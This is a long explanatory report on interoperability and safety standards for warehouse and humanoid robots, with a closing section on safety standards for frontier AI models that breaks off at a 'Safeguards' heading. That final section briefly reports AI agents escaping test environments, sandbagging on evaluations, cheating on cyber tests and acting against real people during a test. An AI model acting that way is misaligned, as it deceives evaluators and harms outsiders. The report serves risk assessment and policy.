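The split between base and horizon limits how far a robot can travel after losing its wireless connection, because it stops at the end of the base. Van Duijkeren and colleagues give 6 metres as an example of a typical base, which a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers in four seconds. A shorter base would stop a disconnected robot sooner, but the fleet manager would have to send updates more often, and a late update would make the robot brake unnecessarily.

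#### Other standards and software

VDA 5050 assumes that one fleet manager controls every robot in the plant. The MassRobotics standard, first published in May 2021, is less ambitious. Kap Choi of the navigation company BlueBotics explains that robots use it to share their identity, size, location, destination, speed and availability. Other software can observe the robots but can't give them tasks, and makers don't have to share their maps. Choi sees no conflict between the two standards and expects a robot could use both.

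Open-RMF is open-source software for sites where several robot fleets each keep their own management software. Each fleet shares its planned routes, and Open-RMF checks these for conflicts and helps the fleets resolve them. It can also connect to lifts and doors.

ROS 2 is an open-source framework for building robots. It passes data between components, such as a camera and a route planner, and can also link robots. But two robots that run ROS 2 may structure their data differently, so they still need a common format for fleet messages. The Technical University of Munich's *Connector software* introduces a program that translates between ROS on a vehicle and VDA 5050. The paper describes adding VDA 5050 to existing systems as very complex, so the ten adapters in the earlier example might be expensive.

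| Standard or software | What it connects | What it carries | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21423 | Robots, fleet managers, building equipment and business software | Data such as position, condition and availability | Safety and navigation |
| VDA 5050 | One fleet manager and its robots | Orders, status reports and permissions | Safety, traffic priorities, lifts and doors, cybersecurity |
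| MassRobotics standard | Robots and any software that observes them | Identity, location, speed and availability | Tasks, maps and safety |
| Open-RMF | Several fleets, lifts and doors | Planned routes and requests for shared equipment | Control inside each robot |
| ROS 2 | Software components, mostly inside a robot | Sensor data and commands | A common format for fleets |

### Two robots at a lift

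Suppose a factory lift has room for only one robot, and a tug and a forklift from different makers reach it at the same time. One fleet manager directs both using VDA 5050, and the factory has marked the lift as a release zone, which a robot may enter only with permission.

Each robot adds a request for access to its status report. The fleet manager grants the tug permission until a set time and puts the forklift in a queue. The forklift would also wait if it got no reply, because under VDA 5050 no answer counts as a refusal. The fleet manager calls the lift over a separate connection, which VDA 5050 leaves out but ISO 21423 covers. The tug rides to the upper floor, switches to that floor's map, drives out and deletes its request, and the forklift goes next.

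If the tug's permission expires while it is halfway through the lift door, the default under VDA 5050 is for it to stop and report an error, which would leave it blocking the lift. The factory can instead set the zone so that a robot continues or clears the area, but someone has to anticipate the problem. Release zones are new in version 3.0, so for an older robot, the fleet manager can release the route only as far as the lift door and extend it once the lift is free.

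#### Who goes first

The fleet manager's software determines that the tug goes before the forklift, because VDA 5050 excludes priorities and the handling of traffic jams. van Duijkeren and colleagues note that the software may serve whichever robot requests access first, but that a method that prevents deadlocks is more suitable. If a third robot were waiting directly outside the lift on the upper floor, the tug couldn't get out and the third robot couldn't get in, even if both were exchanging valid messages.

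Separate fleet managers make the problem harder. If the tug's manager and the forklift's manager shared only the MassRobotics data, each could track where the other's robot was going but couldn't make it wait. Both robots might enter, or both might hold back. O'Shei expects similar trouble under ISO 21423 unless clear rules set which robot yields. He also warns that makers could broadcast their robots' positions while keeping traffic management inside their own closed software. A buyer's robots would then comply with the standard, but the buyer would still depend on one supplier to coordinate them.

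Standard priorities would create new problems where the robots have different owners. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) considers a protocol that would let robots broadcast their priority and cargo, and asks what would stop a logistics company from programming its robots to exaggerate. A traffic authority couldn't easily check whether a robot was carrying medical supplies. Delivery companies that share a pavement have a reason to cheat each other, while a factory running its own robots has little reason to misstate their priority. ISO 21423 doesn't cover this case because it applies only to workplaces where the public is not expected.

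### What shared messages do for safety

The draft of ISO 21423 excluded safety requirements for mobile robot systems, according to ISO. The scope of the published version states that "there are no safety requirements". VDA 5050 also warns readers not to use it as a safety standard.

This makes engineering sense. In the factories that van Duijkeren and colleagues describe, a mobile robot has a separate safety controller connected to certified laser scanners. The scanners monitor an area around the robot that varies with its speed. If a person steps into that area, the controller overrides any other command. It doesn't need a wireless network or a fleet manager, so it works even when both have failed.

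A stop command from a fleet manager is much less dependable. VDA 5050 specifies "best effort" delivery for orders and immediate commands, so the broker doesn't confirm delivery or resend lost messages. That is acceptable for pausing a robot to ease congestion, but it would be reckless to rely on it alone to protect someone standing in the robot's path.

Supporters of common interfaces can reply that shared data still helps. VDA's specification requires each robot to report whether an emergency stop is active and whether something has entered its protective field. If a worker is repairing a shelf, a supervisor can mark the aisle as blocked, and every robot that supports such zones must stay out. In a warehouse with four separate control systems, the supervisor would have to block the aisle four times and might forget one. Since ISO 21423 also covers alarm systems, a fire alarm could in principle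 make every robot move away from the exits.

This reply is convincing for known hazards, but not for a worker who steps out from behind a pallet without warning. Choi points out that the MassRobotics standard lets workers share their locations through mobile devices, but a worker may leave the device in a locker and a visitor may not have one.

TechNewsWorld also expects shared data to reduce collisions, which is plausible where both vehicles send it. But in many factories, robots share lanes with older automated vehicles and forklifts driven by people. Even if every new robot followed ISO 21423, much of the traffic might send no data.

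#### A shared weakness

A common interface can also expose robots from different makers to the same flaw. VDA 5050 specifies no cybersecurity measures and leaves protection to whoever sets up the broker. An attacker who got into a poorly protected broker could send valid orders to every robot in the plant, whoever made it. If each maker's robots had their own system, the attacker might have to break into several to reach them all.

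Suppose a factory has 200 robots split evenly among four interfaces. Each interface has an independent 5% chance per year of a flaw that stops every robot using it. Some robots will stop in about 19% of years, but all 200 will stop in only about one year in 160,000. If all the robots share one interface with the same risk, stoppages will occur in only 5% of years, but each will stop all 200 robots. Both arrangements average 10 stopped robots a year. The factory might manage without 50 robots, but losing all 200 would probably halt production.

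A common interface may well be less likely to have a flaw, because more engineers examine it and one correction can help everyone. If the yearly chance of a flaw fell from 5% to 1%, the average number of robots stopped would fall from 10 to 2. A complete stoppage would still be far more likely than with four separate interfaces. Factories that adopt a common interface therefore need better security than they had on any of the old ones, and a way to keep essential robots running if it fails.

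### Beyond warehouse robots

Newer proposals apply the argument to vocabulary and training data as well as messages. In September 2026, the chip designer Arm proposed a Robotics Capability Framework. Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, argues that terms such as "autonomous", "adaptive" and "collaborative" don't have consistent meanings across the industry (quoted in Takahashi, 2026, *Robotics Capability Framework*). As a result, customers struggle to compare robots, and regulators and insurers struggle to assess them.

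The lack of a shared definition is a real problem, because one maker might call a robot autonomous if it works unattended all night, while another might use the word for a robot that calls for human help every hour. But the proposal comes from Arm, a vendor that doesn't build finished robots but would benefit if more of them used its chip designs. A shared definition would also need a test, because otherwise each maker could choose the most flattering label it could defend.

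#### Data for training humanoids

Humanoid robots learn partly from recordings of other robots at work. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026) describes a planned standard, ISO 26264-1, for managing these recordings from planning to disposal, including their quality, security and privacy. The standard was still a working draft in April 2026.

Liu, Qin and colleagues, who are helping to write the standard, argue in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) that companies can't easily reuse a recording unless it describes the robot's body, the task, the surroundings and the result. The joint movements that let one robot pick up a cup might make a robot with longer arms knock it over. Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection, contains over a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, so developers who use it need to know which kind made each movement.

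A data standard that required accurate timing would serve safety as well as reuse. In one example that Liu and colleagues cite, a timing difference of 849 milliseconds between two machines changed a speed estimate from 6.30 to 2.34 metres per second. They also calculate that if a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, a timing uncertainty of 100 milliseconds makes the distance between them uncertain by 20 centimetres. After a near miss, an investigator whose recording had that uncertainty might be unable to tell whether the robot had kept a safe distance.

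Avoiding the cost of duplicate recordings seems a weaker reason for the standard than making data from different robots comparable. Liu and colleagues give an estimate from autonomous driving that an hour of real-world data costs about $180 to record and $2.20 to simulate. At $180 an hour, the 2,976 hours in AgiBot World, one of the largest robot datasets, would cost about $540,000, which a big robot company could afford to spend again. Liu and colleagues don't offer the figure as an estimate for humanoids, whose data may cost much more because people often steer the robots during recording.

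Shared data can spread flaws just as shared interfaces can. If a popular dataset contained almost no recordings with children nearby, robots trained on it by many makers might behave badly around children. A standard could at least require the dataset's creators to state what it leaves out.

#### China's standards

In early 2026, China published a plan for a family of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical machine. Its six parts cover common terms, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics, so the plan addresses both compatibility and safety.

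A separate voluntary Chinese standard, GB/T 47864-2026, takes effect on 1 February 2027 and covers data interfaces for the systems that dispatch industrial mobile robots. The robot maker Youibot, which helped draft it, argues in a company article on China.com that incompatible protocols and high integration costs have held back large fleets. As evidence of its experience, Youibot describes a group of 80 robots of three types in a chip factory. It deployed the whole group itself, so the project provides little evidence of how well other companies' robots would work in the same fleet.

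Competing formats could undo much of the benefit. If six robot makers each had to support ISO 21423, VDA 5050, the MassRobotics standard and the Chinese interface, they would need 24 adapters, the same number as the custom links in the earlier example. Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026) says it remains unclear how ISO 21423 relates to the formats already in use. It adds that the standard's announcement mentioned no certification scheme or timetable for adoption.

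Certification matters because two products can follow the same standard and still work together poorly. VDA 5050 has many optional features, and a robot must reject an order that contains one it can't handle. A fleet manager and a robot may therefore share only the basic functions. Before buying, a warehouse would want an independent test of the exact fleet manager and robot together, including how they handle a network failure or an expired permission.

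#### When interoperability should not come first

Putting interoperability first is easiest to defend for warehouse robots, because they already have safety standards, so a committee can spend three years on message formats without leaving their users unprotected. It is harder to defend for humanoids. Cutting the power is a common way to stop the industrial arms that ISO 10218 covers, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover robots that have to balance.

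Common data formats could bring humanoids into workplaces sooner by making them cheaper to train. If the formats came well before an agreed safety test, more people would work beside machines that nobody had tested for the danger of falling. For humanoids, the safety standard should come first, or at least at the same time.

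## What safety standards apply to AI-driven robots?

Factory robots had safety standards long before engineers began to train them with AI. Those standards suit a robot arm bolted to the floor. They assume that a stopped machine is safe and that engineers can specify in advance what the safety system has to do. Neither assumption holds for a humanoid robot that has to balance and learned its movements from examples.

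### How engineers set the required reliability

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective systems working correctly. Under the general machinery standard, ISO 12100, designers first list the hazards. They remove what they can, for example by rounding a sharp edge or fitting a weaker motor, and put guards around some of the rest. For the hazards that remain, they add protective functions, such as stopping the robot when someone approaches.

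Protective functions can fail, so designers have to decide how reliable each one must be. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, they rate how severe the injury would be, how often people come near the hazard and whether people could get out of the way. These ratings determine the required performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

| Exposure and chance of escape | Slight injury | Serious injury |
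|---|---|---|
| Rare exposure, people can usually escape | a | c |
| Rare exposure, people can hardly escape | b | d |
| Frequent exposure, people can usually escape | b | d |
| Frequent exposure, people can hardly escape | c | e |

A robot arm needs level d if it could break a worker's ribs and the worker approaches it many times a shift but can usually dodge it. That level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if the safety function wouldn't work when someone needed it, so many dangerous failures hurt nobody. Running day and night, one robot would reach a million hours in 114 years, and a fleet of 500 in 12 weeks.

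ISO 10218 used to require performance level d for almost every safety function of an industrial robot. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the 2025 edition sets a default level for each function. A protective stop, which sensors trigger, needs level d. An emergency stop needs only level c, probably because it is a backup that works only if somebody presses it. Very weak robots usually need only level b. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment. The new edition has given a presumption of conformity in the EU since 7 September 2026.

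#### A stop when someone comes close

The protective stop has to finish before the person reaches the robot, so the sensor must detect people far enough away. ISO 13855 gives the formula for the distance:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection until the robot stops. D allows for an arm reaching in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for measurement errors and similar factors.

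DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through an example with an industrial robot and a sensor mounted above it. The robot stops within 0.3 seconds, during which a person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers 480 mm. The sensor can miss anything thinner than 70 mm, including an outstretched arm, so the calculation adds 850 mm. Position errors and the sensor's limited resolution add another 120 mm. The total safety distance is 1,450 mm, measured from the edge of the area the robot can reach.

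A sensor that detects objects 55 mm thick would detect the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand could get through undetected, and the required distance would fall to 973 mm. Every extra tenth of a second of response time adds 160 mm, which matters if a large vision model has to process each image first. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that designers have to use the model's longest processing time, not its average.

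### When stopping is not safe

An industrial arm's brakes hold it in place without power, but a humanoid can topple even with every joint braked, as Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*. Their report comes from the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, which had more than 60 members. The average humanoid in the group's market survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, enough to trap a small child.

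A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest. Agility Robotics uses a category 1 stop on its humanoid, Digit. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors stay on until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This type of stop can't help if the battery or the balance software has failed.

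Digit also has a separate safety controller for functions that meet level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That is a good sign, but such a rating mostly describes how rarely the system fails to command a stop. It doesn't measure how often the robot stays upright afterwards, which also depends on the floor, the load and what the robot was doing at the time.

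A walking robot also needs more space. Suppose a humanoid walks towards a person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and needs another 0.8 seconds to come to a steady stand. The person covers 1,600 mm in that second. Since the 2024 revision of ISO 13855, designers must also add the distance the hazard moves, which is 600 mm here, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. With the same allowances as in the German example, the robot and the person need to be 3,170 mm apart.

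That still assumes the robot stays upright. To allow for a fall, Prather and Keller suggest, purely as an illustration, a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. This adds 1,630 mm, bringing the total to 4,800 mm. A robot that stopped whenever anyone came within 4.8 metres would get little work done in a busy warehouse.

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, can stop or sit when people are near, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so it should need a smaller safety zone. Humanoids with legs are still less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels, according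 to Claims Journal.

### Controllers that nobody can fully specify

Engineers can test an ordinary safety function because its specification is short. For example, a robot must stop within 0.3 seconds if something interrupts a light beam. Engineers can list the ways the circuit might fail and check each one. But a learned model that detects people in camera images should recognise a person who is crouching, carrying a large box or standing half hidden behind plastic wrap, and nobody can write down every such case.

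A learned model can also fail when nothing is broken. Performance levels are based on failure rates, which suit components that wear out or break at random. But a vision model that never saw a rain cape in training might miss every worker wearing one. In the car industry, ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise because a system isn't good enough at its task. Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need a comparable standard.

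Makers would find it hard to prove a robot's reliability through operating experience. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Level d is much stricter, requiring less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

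Agility's robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if no dangerous failures occurred in that time, that record would rule out only failure rates above roughly one per 22,000 hours. Retraining the model would weaken that evidence, since the new version might fail in situations the old one handled well.

### What the IEEE study group found missing

The study group found no accepted scheme for classifying robots by what they can do, so a buyer can't easily tell which standards apply to a particular humanoid. It decided not to define "humanoid" because every definition it considered was too narrow or too broad to be useful. Instead, it suggested grading all robots on specific features, such as how they behave in an emergency stop. At level 0 the robot loses power, at level 2 it curls up, and at level 4 it always moves so that a sudden collapse would miss anyone nearby.

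The group considers stability the main obstacle. It found no published test designed to measure how well a humanoid keeps its balance. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, refers to tests for wheelchairs. The American standard R15.08 doesn't exclude legged robots, but the only tipping it addresses is caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. The group proposes tests in which engineers push a standing robot, make it carry loads or knock it over deliberately, then record how far it sways, how often it falls and how hard it lands. It accepts that good test results wouldn't guarantee good performance at work, because there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone can test.

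Some of the gaps in standards for human-robot interaction concern physical safety. ISO 10218 now includes limits on how hard a collaborative arm may press or strike a person, but nobody has worked out equivalent limits for a whole humanoid. An emergency button on the robot's body is also a problem, because someone has to approach a machine that may be about to fall in order to press it.

A robot's appearance can also be a hazard. In the group's survey, the most common view was that a humanlike body leads people to overestimate what a robot can sense and understand. Someone who assumes that a robot with a face has seen them may step in front of it. The survey drew only 50 responses, from a mix of experts and lay people, so it can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to run experiments.

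The group's leader, Aaron Prather, works for ASTM International, a standards body that would write some of the tests the report recommends. But *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

### The standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill much of the stability gap. According to ISO, the draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it doesn't cover homes, medical uses or robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely. A humanoid that carried coffee to residents of a care home would therefore fall outside the standard. A second part will cover how companies install the industrial robots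 for particular jobs.

Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier that takes part in the drafting. By June 2026 the document had become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider ISO vote. If the timetable holds, the standard will appear around mid-2028. In Oitzman (2025), *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, Prather estimated that humanoid standards would be finished 18 to 36 months from September 2025.

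Oitzman predicted that companies would be unable to deploy humanoids safely around people until the standards were complete. Agility, which helped propose ISO 25785-1, isn't waiting for it. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the company's Digit 5 robot is due to ship in 2027. Agility can legally ship before the standard is finished because the standard is voluntary, but it has to make its own case that the robot is safe, and its customers have no agreed test for checking that case.

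China plans to make some of its humanoid robot standards mandatory. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a government draft in August proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on nine mandatory ones, including standards for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics. The ethics standard would require a robot to keep indicating that it is a robot and forbid it from encouraging emotional dependence. It would also cover the care of children and elderly people, which ISO 25785-1 leaves out. So far, the ministry is asking only whether to start these projects.

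### A simple system that can overrule a complex one

If nobody can verify a learned controller, engineers can put a simpler system around it, such as the separate safety controller that factory mobile robots already have. The learned controller directs the robot's movements, and the safety controller stops the robot if its speed, position or distance from people passes a limit. Engineers then have to prove only that the safety controller works, which they already know how to do. ISO 10218 sets a reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, which is suitable for some situations.

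This works well for an arm, even if its learned controller behaves strangely. It works less well for a humanoid that uses a learned model to balance, because the safety controller then relies on that model, which may be at fault, to stop the robot safely. Makers could add a second, simpler balance program that only lowers the robot to its knees, but they would have to show that it works from any position the robot might be in.

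The safety layer also protects people only from hazards it can measure. A robot could stay within every speed and distance limit and still hand a scalding drink to someone who can't hold it. To prevent that, the robot would need to understand drinks and people, and engineers can't yet verify that understanding.

Agility is adding protection from outside the robot through a partnership with FORT Robotics. Koetsier describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. A wall camera can cover areas around a corner that the robot's sensors can't reach. The pendant is weaker protection because the supervisor has to notice the danger first. ISO 21423 doesn't cover safety, so any wireless link that people's safety depends on needs its own safety design.

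#### AI inside the safety function

Some robot makers want to use AI to detect people as part of the safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, helps engineers judge how difficult that is. It classifies uses of AI by how much safety depends on them, and AI technology by whether existing safety methods can deal with it. Using a model to plan how to pick up a box is a fairly easy case if an independent system can stop the robot, but using a model to decide whether to trigger that stop is one of the hardest.

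According to the chip company NVIDIA, Agility is building NVIDIA computing hardware and safety software into its system for detecting people. Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter* reports that NVIDIA's inspection programme will also evaluate Agility's technology against TR 5469 and two functional safety standards. The programme prepares products for certification by independent bodies. Their certificates should count for more with buyers than NVIDIA's inspection, since NVIDIA sells the parts it is inspecting.

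An evaluation against TR 5469 also has limited meaning, because this technical report offers guidance and has no requirements a product could fail. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is designed to set requirements, but meeting them can't prove that a vision model will recognise everyone. Makers will probably have to combine the model with a conventional sensor, such as a laser scanner, that detects objects without having to identify them as people.

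#### Recording what happened

In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. For a learned controller, a useful record would include the sensor data, the model's output, whether the safety layer intervened and which software version was running. Without the software version, investigators might test a model that had changed since the accident.

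The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires software-based safety systems in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to record data on their safety decisions. The data must be kept for a year. Manufacturers may argue that a model that stops learning before sale isn't self-evolving, an interpretation that would exempt many robots. Recording data can't prevent the first accident, and it adds to concerns about robots that send data abroad. But if manufacturers had to share records of falls and near misses, regulators would gradually learn failure rates that laboratory tests can't provide.

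### Driverless cars under permits and recalls

Regulators can control a learned system without a complete technical standard, as they do with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. California requires companies to hold permits before they run driverless cars, and a federal agency oversees recalls, but no federal standard specifies how well the software must drive.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has an interest in the result and chose the comparison, but it can't easily hide its crashes because it has had to report them to the federal government since 2021. The human figure is less certain because drivers don't report every minor injury, but an 82% difference is too large for modest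 errors in the comparison to explain.

Waymo's 270 million miles are still too few to say much about deaths. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three over that distance. That average also combines different kinds of road, while most of Waymo's miles probably came from city streets, because it opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important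 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

California was right not to treat the 82% figure as an answer to the freeway problem. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle one situation badly, and because every car runs similar software, the whole fleet may share the fault. The permit let the state remove the cars from the roads where they had failed while leaving them on streets where they probably prevent injuries, which a one-time certificate awarded before sale wouldn't have allowed.

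The case doesn't show that regulation produced Waymo's good record, because there is no similar unregulated company to compare it with. The threat of losing a permit may well have helped. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. But Waymo also had commercial reasons to avoid crashes.

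Regulators couldn't yet run a similar scheme for humanoids. They know how many miles people drive and roughly how often drivers crash, but no one publishes comparable figures on humanoids' working hours, falls and collisions with people. Requiring makers to report those figures from the first deliveries would be cheap and could start before ISO 25785-1 is finished.

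## What should a safety standard for the most advanced AI models require?

Robot safety standards begin with physical hazards, such as a swinging arm or a machine that may fall over, but the main hazard of a frontier model is what could be done with its abilities, either by people or by the model itself when it works as an agent. Developers often discover those abilities only after training, so a standard has to specify which abilities matter, how to look for them and what a developer must do after finding one.

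The most complete agreed text is the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", and companies can sign it as one way to show they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The code isn't strictly a standard, because no standards body has adopted it, but it serves much the same purpose.

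The drafters finished the code a year before agents at several developers broke out of their test environments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, responded to the newer risks in October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper argues that capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now appear during development. AISI hopes to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and it doesn't want to mandate requirements.

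### Process standards set no safety level

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST are much broader. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. NIST's 2023 framework groups its advice under four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out how a system could cause harm), measure and manage.

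Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework sets a limit on risk. Organisations choose their own criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, and users of NIST's framework choose their own risk tolerance. A developer that accepts a 1% yearly chance that its model will cause a major cyberattack could follow the same process, and earn the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as one that accepts 0.001%. By contrast, performance level d for robots sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures.

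A document written for banks, hospitals and shops can't reasonably set one level of acceptable risk for all of them, but a standard for frontier models has less reason not to, because these models are few and pose similar risks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The EU code only partly supplies such definitions, because each developer still proposes its own limits and justifies them to the Commission's AI Office.

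| Subject | EU code of practice | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Developer sets measurable levels and justifies them | Organisation sets its own criteria | Left to the user |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Required for the four named risks | None specified | General advice on measurement |
| Theft of the model | Developer must name the attackers it defends against | No specific level of protection | General advice on security |
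| Decision to release | Report to the AI Office explaining why the risk is acceptable | Internal impact assessment | Advice on deciding whether to proceed |
| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents to authorities | A plan for informing users | Advice to inform those affected |

### One risk from threshold to release

The requirements are easier to judge when applied to a single risk. Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be good at breaking into computer networks, and has to decide whether to release it.

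#### Risk thresholds

The if-then commitments in developers' own frameworks depend on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used them, for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and helping with biological weapons. The EU code requires developers to set at least one threshold above the level their current model has reached, so they always have a next one to watch for.

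The developer in the example sets its threshold at the model taking over a realistic copy of a company network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. Because the developer writes this down before testing, outsiders can later check whether it kept its word. But the choice of half is a judgement, since a criminal who can attack 100 companies would accept a success rate of 5%.

The threshold also has to leave the developer time to react. According to AISI, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If that length doubled every four months and the developer tested every four months, a model at just over half the dangerous level could exceed that level before the next test. The developer would have to act at half the dangerous level or test more often.

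A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would replace the differing thresholds that companies set for themselves with a common scale. Within six months, government agencies would define and publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards required at each level. The proposal takes nuclear facilities as one of its models, but the comparison is limited because officials can classify those facilities largely by the amount of radioactive material on site. Six months might be enough for a first cyber scale, since tests already exist, but it seems far too short for a loss-of-control scale.

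#### Dangerous-capability tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* as ways to find out whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety. To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, for example, testers can build a simulated network and let the model try to break in.

Suppose the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts when testers allow it $50 of computing per attempt, and in 12 of 20 when they allow $1,000. The first result is well below the threshold and the second is above it. In practice, AISI found that raising the computing limit changes the ability that testers measure. A standard could tie the limit to what an attacker would pay, since a gang that expects a $1 million ransom would be willing to spend $1,000.

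A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence. The model may have had poor tools, refused to try, or underperformed on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that some models could sandbag when prompted, but the institute had not yet caught one doing so intentionally in a test run. The EU code therefore requires developers to make state-of-the-art efforts to draw out an ability before concluding that it is absent. It also requires outside evaluators in most cases.

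Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent in the example found a password that a tester had left on the machine, its success would be weak evidence that it could attack a real company. Testers have to review what the agent did as well as its score.

The tests can do harm. In 2026 AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test, because a real attacker would have it, and some of the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered test design before resuming most of them. A government laboratory with three years of experience made this mistake, so a standard should apply to outside testers as well as developers.

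#### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards, so the other protections depend on keeping the weights secure. Developers encrypt the weights, restrict which staff can access them and watch for large data transfers.

A limit on outgoing data can give a developer more time to detect and stop the theft of a model's weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and outgoing data is limited to 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes 23 days. At 100 megabytes per second, it takes less than six hours, so a thief could finish overnight.

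Evidence that a developer's security works comes from audits and from hired hackers who try to break in. If the hackers fail, the developer learns only that one team couldn't break in within its budget. An intelligence agency has more money and can recruit an employee. The EU code addresses this by requiring each developer to state which attackers its security should withstand, including insiders, so outsiders can at least see which ones it makes no claim about.

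*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible improvements. Hardware that protects weights and other sensitive components while a model is running ranked fourth in importance, auditing protocols seventh, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and security tests to AI developers. This is a reason for some caution about the ranking of audits, but much less about the rankings of hardware.

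Even perfect protection of the weights in the example may give companies only a few months to repair their networks before criminals can legally get a similar model. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

#### Safeguards

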